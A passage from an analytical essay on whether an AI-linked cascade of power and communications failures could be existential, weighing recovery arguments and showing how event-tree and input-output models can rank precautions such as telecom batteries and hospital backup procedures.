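If p were 1% and Q were 99%, the result would be one in 10,000. Evidence about power grids and shared models bears mostly on p. Someone who claims that a cascade would be existential also has to explain why Q would be low, given that people live in many places, some depend much less on infrastructure than others, and survivors can adapt and rebuild. Showing that recovery would be slow isn't enough, because a society that hasn't recovered after ten years might still recover later.

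There are good replies to this, some of which can draw on the same paper. A cascade could itself lower Q. Communications failures delay repairs, which makes communications worse. A country may still have engineers and spare parts but no way to get them to the right place. Backups that look separate can fail together if they all need the same network. The worst catastrophes might therefore be the hardest to recover from, in which case an average Q based on milder ones would be too high.

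Past recoveries also offer limited reassurance about a global cascade. Earlier disasters left unaffected regions that could send help, and after their blackout, Spain and Portugal could reconnect to a working European grid. A failure on every continent might leave no region able to help. The record of recoveries is necessarily incomplete too, because nobody would have survived to record a disaster that wiped out humanity.

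A further objection is that precautions shouldn't require a complete causal account, since governments buy vaccines and inspect dams without proof that the worst case would happen. This is right about policy, but it doesn't make the worst case more likely. The cascades cited as evidence in this field lasted hours or days, and nobody has shown a mechanism by which one would permanently prevent rebuilding. On present evidence, Sienicki and Sienicki have the stronger argument. A cascade could still kill a great many people without coming near any of their three outcomes, which is reason enough to prevent one.

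### What an estimate can support

A yearly probability for an AI-caused cascade would currently be little more than a guess. The same calculations can still help compare precautions, because many of the errors cancel out. For example, halving the share of faults that staff miss halves the result of the simple event tree, whether the starting figure is 0.002 or 0.02.

In the version with heatwaves, halving the share of missed faults during heatwaves would reduce long disruptions by almost half, compared with less than 1% for the same improvement in ordinary conditions. A manager can therefore justify having extra staff on duty in hot weather without knowing whether the true rate is once in 43 years or once in 200.

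The input-output model can also rank precautions. In the worked example, hospitals lost about 10% of their service. If better batteries cut telecoms' dependence on power from 0.6 to 0.1, that loss would fall to 8.7%. If radios and paper records instead halved hospitals' dependence on telecoms, it would fall to 6.6%.

An assessor should then vary the uncertain inputs and check whether the plans still rank the same. If telecoms' original dependence on power were 0.9 instead of 0.6, hospitals would still lose 8.7% with the batteries and would lose 7.4% with the radios and paper, so the radios and paper would remain the better plan for them. If a plausible change to an input reversed the ranking, the assessor should measure that input next. For example, a hospital could switch off its telecoms link during a drill and count how many patients it can still treat.
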